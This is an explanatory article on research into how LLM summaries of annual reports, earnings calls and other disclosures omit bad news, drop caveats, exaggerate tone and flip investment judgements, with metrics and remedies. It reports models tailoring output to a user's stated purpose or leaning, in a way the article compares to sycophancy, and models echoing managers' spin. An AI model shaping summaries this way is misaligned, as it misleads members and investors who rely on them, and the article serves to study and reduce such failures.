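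The researchers' main evidence that the summaries preserved real information comes from share prices. They measured how each company's shares moved, relative to the market, in the two trading days from the document's release. For earnings calls, a statistical model using the original's tone explained 7.3% of the variation in these movements, and one using the summary's tone explained 14.1%. For MD&As, the original's tone had almost no reliable connection with share prices, while the summary's tone had a strong one. The results were similar for documents from 2022, which GPT-3.5 could not have seen in training.

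This is impressive for a model that nobody had trained to predict share prices, but it is much weaker evidence that the summaries removed spin. Huang and colleagues found that abnormal tone also lifts share prices at first, so a summary that repeated or even strengthened the managers' spin could fit the immediate reaction very well. Kim and colleagues found no reversal over periods of up to 30 days, but that is too short to rule out one that takes a quarter or two.

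Share prices are also a poor guide to whether a summary kept the bad news that members need. A large pay rise for a chief executive may barely affect the value of a big company, so a summary could leave it out and still match the market's reaction, even though it is the most important fact for shareholders voting on pay. Unions and charities have no share price to check against.

The main tests in *Bloated Disclosures* cannot separate news from spin, but the underlying data could help. Most of the documents are old enough that the companies' later profits are known. Researchers could calculate each document's abnormal tone and check whether GPT-3.5 made the tone more positive when it summarized the most heavily managed ones. They could also list the losses and warnings in a sample of reports and count how many appear in the summaries.

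The closest the researchers come to such a count is a small check of what the model had removed. They gave GPT-4 the originals and summaries of 20 MD&As and asked it to explain the deletions. It classed 32.5% of them as boilerplate, 18% as repetition, 15.5% as recaps of earlier years and 13% as excessive detail. One model's explanation of another's omissions is weak evidence. A member may also need the recap of earlier years to see that this year's "strong" profit is lower than last year's.

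The paper's one detailed example is a bit more reassuring. In November 2022, Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, gave a very cheerful account of a disappointing quarter, and the company dismissed him less than two weeks later. GPT-3.5 cut nearly two paragraphs about Halloween celebrations and a family visit to Disneyland down to one short sentence. It kept the operating losses and the plans to deal with them, but also Chapek's upbeat tone.

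### Counting what the model left out as bloat

Kim and colleagues also used the summaries to measure how padded the original documents were:

Bloat = (length of original − length of summary) ÷ length of original

If GPT-3.5 cut a 10,000-word section to 2,500 words, the section's bloat would be 0.75, about the average for an MD&A. One Disney call scored the highest of the company's calls in the sample, and it stayed highest when the researchers summarised each of them 50 times.

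Bloat was higher when companies made losses or had more volatile earnings. That fits with managers padding out bad news, although bad news may also take longer to explain. Share prices also reflected information less efficiently when disclosures were bloated, and investors seemed to be less equally informed. So the measure probably captures some padding.

The formula treats whatever the model removes as less relevant, though, which is awkward for members. If GPT-3.5 had dropped the auditor's warning from the invented union's report, the formula would have counted the warning as bloat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the removed text isn't all noise and that different readers need different details. They had in mind an investor with limited time who wants the main message about a company's prospects. A member deciding whether to re-elect the leaders may need a detail that such an investor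 would skip.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current models can read a whole MD&A without splitting it up. Nobody appears to have repeated the amplification test with these models, so it is unclear whether they still exaggerate tone. The closest recent work, *Can AI Read Between The Lines?* (Kubica, 2025), looks at how well models recognise tone. It compares Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini on Microsoft's earnings calls, and reports that they often struggled with managers' hedged and strategically ambiguous language. A model that misreads a hedge may not preserve it in a summary, but the paper did not test this and covered only one company.

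### Telling the model what the answer is for

The person asking can also influence the result without meaning to. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), Cao, Jiang and Xu tested whether telling an LLM the purpose of a task changes its answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1 for a given month between 2022 and 2024. A second prompt was identical except for one added sentence, in which they told the model that the score would later help predict the company's share returns for that month.

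The researchers then ranked the companies by score each month. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth:

| Period | Purpose stated | Purpose not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's training data ended | 1.55% a month | 1.07% a month |
| After the training data ended | 2.27% a month | 2.24% a month |

The extra sentence made the scores better at predicting returns only for months whose outcomes the model could already have learned. Cao and colleagues conclude that stating the purpose led the model to use hindsight instead of scoring only the call. They found the same pattern when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 and when they asked for scores of competitive pressure to help predict earnings.

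For example, the researchers asked GPT-5, which shows some of its reasoning, to score First Republic, a US bank, for April 2023. US regulators seized the bank on 1 May. When the researchers stated the purpose, GPT-5 mentioned the coming failure in its reasoning and gave a score of −0.55. When they didn't, it described the managers as "defensive but constructive" and gave +0.3.

The −0.55 is a biased measurement of the call, since nobody could have known about the seizure at the time. The +0.3 should worry a member more, because GPT-5, working from the transcript alone, largely accepted the tone of managers whose bank was about to fail. This is only one case, and the researchers picked it for its stark contrast.

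Leaving out the purpose was not enough to prevent the bias. In another test, Cao and colleagues kept the prompt neutral but put a short exchange before it, in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model answered. This had about as much effect as stating the purpose. In the prompt that did state the purpose, they also tried telling the model to check its reasoning for hindsight and rely less on anything outside the transcript, which reduced the effect by about 45%.

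These tests all measured numerical scores. Cao and colleagues describe a biased summary, but their summariser is an imaginary human assistant who plays up the strengths of successful job candidates after learning that the summaries will be used to judge the recruiters. Their hindsight result probably matters little to a member with a new report, because the model usually doesn't know what happened next. It matters more for old reports. If someone asks for a summary of a failed company's last healthy-looking report, to find out what members could have known, the model's knowledge of the failure may bias the summary.

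Cao and colleagues argue that models learn to be helpful for whatever purpose the user reveals, an idea that could easily apply to new reports too. They compare the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with a user's stated beliefs. Suppose a union member tells a chatbot, "I'm voting against the general secretary. Summarise this report." The chatbot might give more space to the 9% pay rise than it would for a supporter, and might tell the supporter more about the training centre. Both summaries could be accurate, and each would make its reader more certain. This is a reasonable guess from the experiment, but we can't tell from a change in a score how much a summary would change or which facts it would lose.

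Members can still give a chatbot explicit priorities, as Trienes and colleagues recommend, if they name the subjects without suggesting which answer they want. This approach had some success even with GPT-3.5. When Kim and colleagues asked it for summaries limited to financial performance, or to environmental and social issues, the tone of each kind helped to explain share price reactions. It is also sensible to ask in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, especially if members have been complaining to it about the directors.

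## What tests of faithfulness and omission find

A summary can match a report's tone exactly and still leave out the auditor's warning. To find such omissions, someone has to list the facts in the report and look for each one in the summary. They also have to look for each of the summary's claims in the report, to check that the summary added nothing.

### Two scores

A grader, who may be a person or an LLM, first splits the text into single facts. FActScore, a method from academic research, does this to a machine's text and then checks whether a source supports each fact, as AllMind's *How Accurate Are AI Earnings Call Summaries?*, a guide from a software vendor, explains. Doing the same to the report as well gives two scores:

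Faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

Coverage = important source facts that the summary keeps ÷ all important source facts

The chatbot's summary of the invented union's report contains two claims, that income rose 4% to £10.4m and that the union opened a training centre. The report supports both, so faithfulness is 2/2, or 100%. The summary omits all four facts that members needed to judge their leaders (the building sale, the fall in membership, the pay rise and the legal claim), so coverage is 0/4.

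If the chatbot had added that this was the union's third year of growth, faithfulness would drop to 2/3 and coverage would stay at zero. If it had added the pay rise instead, faithfulness would be 3/3 and coverage 1/4. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its summaries contain no false claims, even if members would learn nothing about pay from them.

Each score is easy to maximise on its own. A summary of one true sentence is perfectly faithful, and a copy of the whole report has perfect coverage, so a useful test reports both scores along with the summary's length. Both scores also count each fact separately and give it equal weight. The claim about income gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it misleads anyone who doesn't know about the sale, and leaving out the sale lowers coverage no more than leaving out the fall in membership.

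### Choosing the important facts

Depending on which facts go on the list, the union summary's coverage can be anything from 0% to 100%:

| Facts on the list | Kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts in the report | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| The four that members need to judge their leaders | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| The two the general secretary would like members to remember | 2 of 2 | 100% |

Experts are not a complete answer, since those who rated research papers for Trienes and colleagues disagreed widely about what was important.

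Medicine has a partial solution to the problem of omissions. Hospitals increasingly use LLMs to draft summaries of patients' records, and *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure in these summaries. The paper describes a program trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. The program predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included, and flags any that are missing from the machine's summary. In a test on admissions to a large academic medical centre, it predicted the clinicians' choices better than every other method tested, including asking an LLM directly. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 US cents, cheap enough to do routinely.

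This would be difficult to copy for annual reports because, although there are plenty of human-written summaries to learn from, the leaders wrote many of them. A doctor who summarises a patient's stay has little reason to hide the diagnosis from the next doctor, but a chair's letter may leave out a pay rise, and a program trained on such letters would learn to check for a sentence about the training centre and not for the pay rise. Unions offer a better starting point, because the statement that a UK union must send its members has to include the leaders' pay and the auditor's report. A coverage test could use those required items as its list.

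*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests for omissions by changing the source instead of searching the summary for a missing fact. In the union's case, the test might replace the 9% pay rise in the report with a 2% rise and measure how much the probability a model assigns to the same summary falls. It should fall a lot if the summary mentions the 9% rise, and change little if the summary omits pay.

They tested this on 80 pairs of cases from a collection of meeting transcripts, where the summary covered a fact in one case and omitted it in the other. Across four models, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one covered fact and one omitted fact at random, it would tell which was which about four times in five. That is promising but not reliable enough to establish whether a particular summary dropped a particular warning. The method also needs access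 to the probabilities inside the model, which a chatbot doesn't normally show its users, and somebody has to choose which fact to change.

### When an LLM does the grading

Checking every fact in hundreds of long reports by hand would take far too long, so researchers often use an LLM as the grader. Its mistakes can make poor summaries look better and good ones look worse. Suppose a report has 20 important facts, a summary keeps two of them, and the grader judges each fact correctly 90% of the time. On average, it will credit the summary with 1.8 of the two facts it includes and 1.8 of the 18 it omits, so measured coverage will be 18% instead of the true 10%. A summary that keeps 18 of the facts would score 82% instead of 90%. Testing thousands more summaries would not correct this bias.

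Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that rewording the grader's instructions or switching to another model could change results enough to reverse a ranking. The margins of error usually published leave out this variation, and they become more misleading as the sample grows. A different grader might well reverse the order of two chatbots whose faithfulness scores are two or three points apart.

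Graders disagree most when the task calls for judgement. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, three leading models used the same scoring guide to rate how exposed jobs are to AI. They agreed as little as 57% of the time, and the highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. Checking whether a summary mentions a pay rise is much simpler than rating an accountant's exposure to AI. But deciding whether the pay rise belongs on the list of important facts also takes judgement, and a test that leaves that decision to an LLM could have the same problem.

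### True claims and missing facts

The available tests generally find far more omissions than inventions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers that three models and human experts gave to questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced very few, but all three left out a lot of what the experts included.

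Most of those omissions were minor, but some were worrying. On questions about a paper's methods, the models often failed to mention the sample size, the country where the study took place or possible errors in the paper. Readers use these details to judge how much to trust a result, much as they use an auditor's note in a set of accounts. The models also added many correct points that the experts had not made, including some pivotal ones. The comparison counts differences from the experts, so an "omission" may sometimes be a point that only the experts thought worth making.

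The three models also tended to add the same things. If their omissions overlap in the same way, a member who asks a second chatbot to check the first will often get the same gaps from both.

Financial reports are harder to summarise than research papers because so much of their content is in tables. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had several models summarise the MD&A sections of 1,000 10-Ks. The models are now very old, but few studies have traced so closely where a summary's contents come from. The average section had about 17,000 words and 485 numbers. GPT-4's summaries averaged 422 words and six numbers, and Claude 2.1's averaged 230 words and nearly 12 numbers.

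A typical section had about 300 numbers that appeared only in tables. GPT-4 included one of these in roughly every third or fourth summary, and Claude 2.1 included about one per summary. Companies normally set out directors' pay in a table, so a model that rarely used figures from tables would probably miss it unless the text repeated them. In GPT-4's summaries, more than 60% of the sentences that the researchers could trace to a single source sentence came from the first fifth of the section. When they shuffled the paragraphs, GPT-4 still drew more on whatever came first. Claude 2 tended to use the same content in its new positions, which suggests that it selected material by content.

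The models made numerical errors about 5% of the time. In some of these, the summary attached a figure from the report to the wrong item. A member who searched the report for the number would find it and might wrongly conclude that the claim was sound. An automatic check for exact matches would miss these errors too. Almost a quarter of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries did not appear in the report, but models often rounded figures or calculated the difference between two of them, so the same check would also mark correct calculations as inventions.

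A faithfulness score will also miss a change of tone, because a model can change the tone using only true claims, by choosing which ones to include. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested five families of models on summarising and on checking news stories, and found that the output changed the sentiment of the source in 26% of cases.

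Public rankings of models are little help here. The AI company Vectara publishes a leaderboard that measures how well models' summaries stick to their sources. AllMind warns against applying the leaderboard's figures to earnings calls, where a model has to keep track of several speakers, financial periods, ranges, prepared remarks and answers to questions. Annual reports raise similar problems and are longer. Even a good faithfulness leaderboard would give the union summary full marks.

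### Errors that repeat

Omissions do the most harm when a model makes them every time. A member could recover most of the facts a chatbot dropped at random by asking for three summaries, but more summaries will not help if it always drops the same kind of fact, and every member who uses that chatbot will miss the same things. Trienes and colleagues found rankings that were stable from one run to the next, which makes consistent omissions more likely than random ones.

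*LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal (revised July 2026), studies the problem in company disclosures. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, the researchers had four models (GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B) summarise the risk factors and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024, and examined how omission and injection affected the results.

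The documents are well chosen for members. Lawyers strongly influence the risk factors, while managers talk more freely on an earnings call, so a model that handles one well may do badly on the other. The twenty years of filings also cover the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, when a missing risk would have mattered greatly. However, all four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates may not apply to the chatbots members use now.

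### What an investor needed

FutureSearch, which uses LLMs to forecast companies' finances, has a more practical test of importance. A fact belongs in the summary if it helps to predict how the company will do. In its *How to Analyze 10-K Filings With LLMs (Without Getting Fooled)*, an analyst describes comparing LLM analyses of every S&P 500 company's 10-K with long-term forecasts of its revenue, margins and payouts. An LLM then picked out the facts that had been most useful.

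Plain requests for a summary produced text that looked excellent but dwelt on descriptions of the business, statements of strategy, and environmental and social disclosures, which rarely helped the forecasts. The facts that did help were often dull and specific:

- Skyworks, a chip company, said it wanted to depend less on its largest customer. Apple's share of its revenue rose from 58% to 69% in two years.
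- Supermicro, which makes servers, more than doubled its revenue, but its operations used up $2.5 billion in cash after generating $664 million the year before.
- Universal Health Services, a hospital company, had lost two jury verdicts worth $180 million in total. It faced about 40 similar claims, with $221 million of insurance left for the period.
- Truist, a bank, had aimed for a return of 18–20% on one measure of its shareholders' capital and achieved 12.3%.

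Each of these undercuts a more flattering statement. The Truist example is especially useful to shareholders because it compares what the leaders promised with what they delivered. A summary can easily miss it, since the promise may be in last year's report. The Skyworks trend was visible only in the 10-K's comparison tables, which older models barely used.

The same thing happened with the shorter documents that announce a company's results. FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters* found that LLMs favoured chief executives' quotes, visions and product launches. The quotes appeared in every release but mattered to the forecast in perhaps eight of the 50 most useful releases. The models tended to omit details such as differences between parts of a business. At Starbucks, for example, the operating margin in North America fell from 21.0% to 13.3%,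 and transactions fell 3% even though prices had gone up.

These articles are a practitioner's observations and give no omission rate. For instance, they report that differences between segments were useful at 34 of the 50 companies, but not how many of the summaries for those 34 left them out. The standard is FutureSearch's own forecasts, which the articles do not check against what later happened to the companies.

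FutureSearch's list of essentials also suits an investor better than a member. A summary could score 100% on it and be nearly useless at an annual meeting, because the list covers lawsuits, cash, customers and missed targets, but not directors' pay or the auditor's report. The analyst also tells the LLM to ignore the biographies of managers and board members, which a shareholder may want before voting on a director's re-election, and unchanged accounting policies, which can explain how a company arrived at its profit.

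The analyst's remedy, which is easier to adapt, was to replace the general request with a series of narrow ones, such as a request to list every one-off gain or charge above 5% of quarterly earnings and explain its cause. A similar question about the union's report would have turned up the building sale, since £0.9m is 9% of the union's income. With the best models of late 2025, one detailed prompt was enough for earnings releases. The analyst was less sure about 10-Ks, where several passes through the document, each with a different question, might work better.

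### Caveats that disappear

A missing caveat is harder to count than a missing figure, because the claim it limited is still in the summary, perhaps almost word for word. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests for missing caveats. It compared 4,900 summaries from 10 models with the original scientific papers to see whether the summaries drew broader conclusions.

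They checked whether a model turned a statement about the people in a study into one about people in general, turned "worked" into "works", or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one case, a trial had found that a diabetes drug at two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's version called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for that group, leaving out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo. A summary of a company report would make a similar change if it turned "sales rose in the three months after we refitted our German stores" into "refitting stores raises sales".

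Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained many more:

| Model | Broad conclusions after a plain request | After an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The right-hand column is surprising because asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with both requests. Claude was the exception. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have prompted the models to produce them, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. A member shouldn't assume that adding "be accurate" to a request will preserve the caveats.

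Human summarisers did better. The researchers compared machine summaries of 100 full medical articles with the summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the machine versions. But these specialists set a high standard, and a company's press office, which has reasons to exaggerate, might have done much worse.

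Some of the changes the researchers counted are also fairly harmless. In one example, a DeepSeek summary changed a study's conclusion that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated". That would mislead few readers. The tense may matter more in an annual report, since "the company met its debt payments" and "the company meets its debt payments" give a lender or shareholder quite different assurances.

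The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think this may come from training models on human ratings, if raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. The study can't show whether the trend continued in the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. The researchers report that no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model they tested, produced broad conclusions in 40 summaries of the 100 abstracts, twice as many as the originals, and the difference only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

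### Disagreement that disappears

A summary can lose dissent in two ways. It can leave out a single fact, such as a report's statement that 30% of shareholders voted against the directors' pay. And when an LLM condenses many separate opinions, such as the speeches at a union conference or savers' replies to a pension consultation, it may describe an agreement that did not exist.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this with film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics took opposite views on at least one aspect, such as the script or the pacing. The researchers gave models all the reviews of a film with special instructions for merging them, and an LLM graded how clearly each summary showed the disagreements, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 6.7, the mid-sized Qwen3-14B 6.4, and two small Llama models 3.3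 and 1.2.

They then had a separate program combine the opinions instead of the LLM. A model first recorded whether each critic liked or disliked each aspect, the program worked out the position that disagreed least with the critics as a whole, and the LLM put that position into words. The two Llama models rose to 6.8 and 6.4, about level with GPT-5's first result. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and saw a similar pattern. The Llama models often reported only the majority view, while GPT-5 explicitly separated majority from minority opinions.

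A strong model with careful instructions can therefore avoid much of the loss of dissent. The study did not test what GPT-5 does when someone simply asks for a summary, which is how most members would use it. Film reviews are also an easy case in one respect, because each has roughly equal weight. At a union conference, one speaker may represent a branch of 20,000 members and another only themselves. A model that gives each speech equal weight could include every view and still get the balance of opinion badly wrong.

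It also matters who commissions the summary. If pension trustees use an LLM to condense savers' replies and publish only the summary, savers can't check whether it kept the objections. Missing objections would be easier to notice if the trustees also published a count of replies for and against each proposal, like the one the film study used internally.

### The strongest current models

Most of these results come from models that were at least a year old by December 2026. No published test appears to measure how much of an annual report's bad news the newest models keep, so the best evidence about them is indirect.

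The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round that gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a second set of results, from November, for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none of which met the employee standard.

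In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about letting an LLM grade LLM-written summaries.

The newest models would probably do better on an annual report than on Epoch's tasks, because finding the main result in a body of research is harder than summarising a report whose writers have put what they consider the main points at the front. But the report is easier to summarise only because the leaders have already chosen what to emphasise, and a model that is weak at recognising what matters is more likely to follow their choice.

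## How summaries changed investment judgements on large US companies

Lee and colleagues measured how summaries affect a reader's judgement, which a count of omitted facts doesn't show. They used an LLM as the reader. Other LLMs summarised companies' disclosures, and the reader model judged each company's prospects once from the full text and once from the summary. A decision flip is a case where the two judgements differ.

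### Twenty bullet points and two judges

The documents were 300 MD&A sections from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies and covering the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. In *Flippin’ heck*, a newsletter article about the study, Klement (2026) identifies the four summarising models as versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The plain prompt asked for the most material facts in exactly 20 bullet points, one fact in each.

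The researchers used two small models as judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Based on what a text implied, each model assigned probabilities to three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish), or anything in between (neutral). An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers averaged three readings of each text.

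The judges were told to use only the text and to ignore the share price and anything they already knew about the company. But the prompt included the company's name, so they may still have used some outside knowledge. That knowledge would have affected their judgements of both the full text and the summary, so it would probably have hidden flips rather than created them.

### Flips and distances

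Lee and colleagues used two measures:

Flip rate = documents whose most likely label changed ÷ all documents

Total variation distance = ½ × the sum of the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring plus and minus signs

Suppose that a judge gives these probabilities:

| | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the full text | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| From the summary | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
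| Size of change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The changes add up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.3. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts any probability that moves between labels twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The most likely label changed from neutral to bullish, so this is also a flip.

The distance is useful because a label can flip after a trivial change in probability. If a judge gave neutral 0.41 and bullish 0.39 from the full text, and swapped those probabilities when given the summary, the label would flip but the distance would be only 0.02. A summary could also raise the probability of bullish from 0.5 to 0.9, a distance of 0.4, without flipping the label.

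### How often the judgement changed

These are the flip rates for plain-prompt summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged over the two judges:

| | MD&A sections | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Judge read the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Same judge reread the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The bottom row shows how often a judge contradicted itself with no summary involved. Gemini did so for 11.0% of the MD&A sections and 8.8% of the calls, so Claude Haiku must have been much more consistent. After subtracting this noise, the summary itself seems to have changed the judgement for roughly one filing in four and one call in five. The distances followed the same pattern. With Gemini as the judge, the average distance for MD&A sections was 0.172 after a plain summary and 0.078 after rereading.

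Klement overstates the result a little by describing the flips as changes from buy to sell or from sell to buy, and would not trust a tool that made such changes to a quarter or a third of a portfolio. A move between neutral and bullish also counts as a flip, so complete reversals may be much rarer. The judges were also instructed to estimate what the disclosure implied without considering whether the shares were already expensive, so a bullish label was not advice to buy.

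Longer summaries helped only partly. Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 5 bullet points to 40 on a subset of 150 documents. The average distance fell as the summaries grew, especially between 20 and 40 bullet points, but judgements still flipped much more often than they did on rereading.

Gemini's judgement flipped more often when the researchers had the model summarise each chunk of a document separately and joined the results, within the same overall length. It flipped for 37.0% of MD&A sections and 31.6% of calls, compared with 33.0% and 23.9% for a plain summary of the whole text. Programs that shorten a text by deleting its least informative words had even higher flip rates, between 39% and 53%. Most members will never use such a program, but a chatbot may well split a long annual report without their knowledge.

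### The missing context

This is partly because the summaries left out much of the context, the kind of fact that the building sale provided for the invented union's 4% rise in income. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections and 9% of those in the summaries.

The plain prompt's rule against combining facts in one bullet point may have caused some of this loss. The building sale would have needed its own bullet point, so the model would have had to choose it over other facts in the report. A member who types "summarise this" sets no such rule, and might get a sentence that covers both the rise and the sale.

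To test whether the missing context mattered, Lee and colleagues took summaries that had caused a flip, added back the context facts the summaries had left out, and had the judge read them again. For MD&A sections, this restored the original judgement in 37% of cases. Because adding any text might change the judge's answer, they also tried adding boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing, which restored it about half as often, in 16–19% of cases. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19–27%, which would be expected if their summaries had lost less context.

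Even with the context restored, 63% of the MD&A flips remained, so missing context can't be the only cause. The test is also slightly circular. The LLM that sorted the facts into types was told to count a fact as context if removing it would change how the judge interpreted a headline, so it is not very surprising that restoring such facts changed the judge's interpretation.

In the sorting, an LLM given a list and a precise question could recognise many of the facts that mattered, even though the summarising models had left most of them out. A member might therefore do better to ask, "Which statements in this report change how I should read the headline figures?" than to ask for a summary.

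### No common bias towards good news

Lee and colleagues found that the summarising models differed in the size and direction of their effects, with some pushing the judge towards bearish labels and others towards bullish ones. They did not find that most flips went from bearish or neutral towards bullish, the pattern expected if machine summaries systematically favoured the leaders.

Alessa and colleagues also found shifts in both directions when they tested older models outside finance. In summaries of news interviews, most shifts were from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral. In summaries of product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral.

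This is only partly reassuring, because a member can't see which way a particular chatbot leans. Across all 597 documents, summaries by two different models led to the same judgement about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from the judge's own inconsistency, but two shareholders using different chatbots could still form different views of a company from the same filing. The models' errors may partly cancel out in a vote if members use many different ones, but if most members use the same model, its lean could affect the result.

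### Lockheed Martin and Golden Dome

One of the study's examples comes from an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the US defence company. The managers described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as a business opportunity that was still fluid and that they could not yet put a figure on. They also warned that, although the company had taken charges for losses on older programmes, they could not rule out more problems.

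GPT-5.4-mini described munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" in its summary and left out the warning about the older programmes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the warning and included the point that nobody could quantify Golden Dome until the government had settled its design and budget. Gemini rated the full call and DeepSeek's summary neutral, but rated GPT-5.4-mini's summary bullish.

GPT-5.4-mini's summary made Golden Dome sound like an established source of new business, when it was only a possible one. The model had not invented anything outright, and a search of the transcript for "Golden Dome" would have found plenty of enthusiastic remarks.

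Lee and colleagues do not say which quarter's call this was, but the one in July 2025 shows how much such caveats can matter. According to AlphaStreet's *Lockheed Martin Corporation (LMT) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company had just recorded losses of about $1.6 billion on a classified aircraft programme and two helicopter programmes. A shareholder needed two exchanges from the call to judge the managers' optimism. In one, an analyst asked why investors should believe the company now had the risks under control, since the promised changes sounded like those announced two quarters earlier. In the other, a different analyst asked whether the company had quantified Golden Dome, and the chief executive, Jim Taiclet, replied that there were no contracts or bid proposals yet.

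DeepSeek's summary described Lockheed as "well-positioned" for Golden Dome without attributing the claim to the company's managers, so their opinion read like a fact. Lockheed Martin (2025) used almost the same words about itself in the press release for its July results. The flip test can't detect the missing attribution, because the judge read the same optimistic claim in the full call.

### Three ways to reduce the flips

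The simplest remedy Lee and colleagues tried was a better prompt. In their context prompt, they also asked for 20 bullet points, but each could make a complete point instead of stating a single fact. They told the model to keep whatever gives a number its meaning, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, and to keep facts explaining why a trend was strong, weak or uncertain. They did not ask for equal amounts of good and bad news, and they asked for caveats only where these materially changed the interpretation. For the union's report, a prompt like this should produce "Income rose 4%, but only because of a building sale" instead of "Income rose 4%".

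The context prompt also described how the summary would be tested. Another model would judge the company from the bullet points, which should lead to the same judgement as the full text. A member could give a model similar instructions for a vote on a director without revealing which way they were leaning.

Another remedy was to merge two summaries. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarised the document with the plain prompt, and an LLM combined the results into a list of 20 points. The merged list can include a fact that one model left out. But the merging LLM was not given the original document, so it could not restore a fact that both models had left out, or check which summary was right when the two conflicted.

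The most elaborate remedy was to check two summaries against the source:

1. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarise the document with the context prompt.
2. An LLM agent compares the two summaries and looks for claims or omissions that differ.
3. The agent searches the document for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks.
4. It rates each claim as supported, unclear or overclaiming, and each important passage as covered, partly covered or missed.
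5. It chooses the summary that overclaims less. If they are about equal, it chooses the one that covers more of the important passages.

The agent chooses a summary and uses it unchanged. In the Lockheed case, it chose DeepSeek's. Both Lockheed summaries came from the prompt that asked for context, but GPT-5.4-mini still exaggerated.

For MD&A sections, averaged over the two judges, the results were:

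| Method | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 31.5% |
| Merging two summaries | 25.6% |
| Context prompt | 21.2% |
| Checking two summaries against the source | 19.5% |
| Rereading the full text, with no summary | 7.0% |

The context prompt's improvement was statistically significant for MD&A sections with both judges, but not for earnings calls with either judge. Checking was significantly better than the plain prompt for MD&A sections with both judges, but for earnings calls only with Gemini. It was significantly better than merging only for MD&A sections with Claude Haiku. Checking's small advantage over the context prompt was never significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

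Lee and colleagues also tested how much the checking itself contributed, by picking one of the two context-prompt summaries of each document at random instead of having the agent choose. With random picks, the investment judgement flipped for 22.3% of MD&A sections and 22.2% of calls, compared with 20.3% and 18.5% with the agent's choices. Only the difference for calls was significant. For filings, nearly all the benefit came from the prompt, so a member with only one chatbot could still get most of it.

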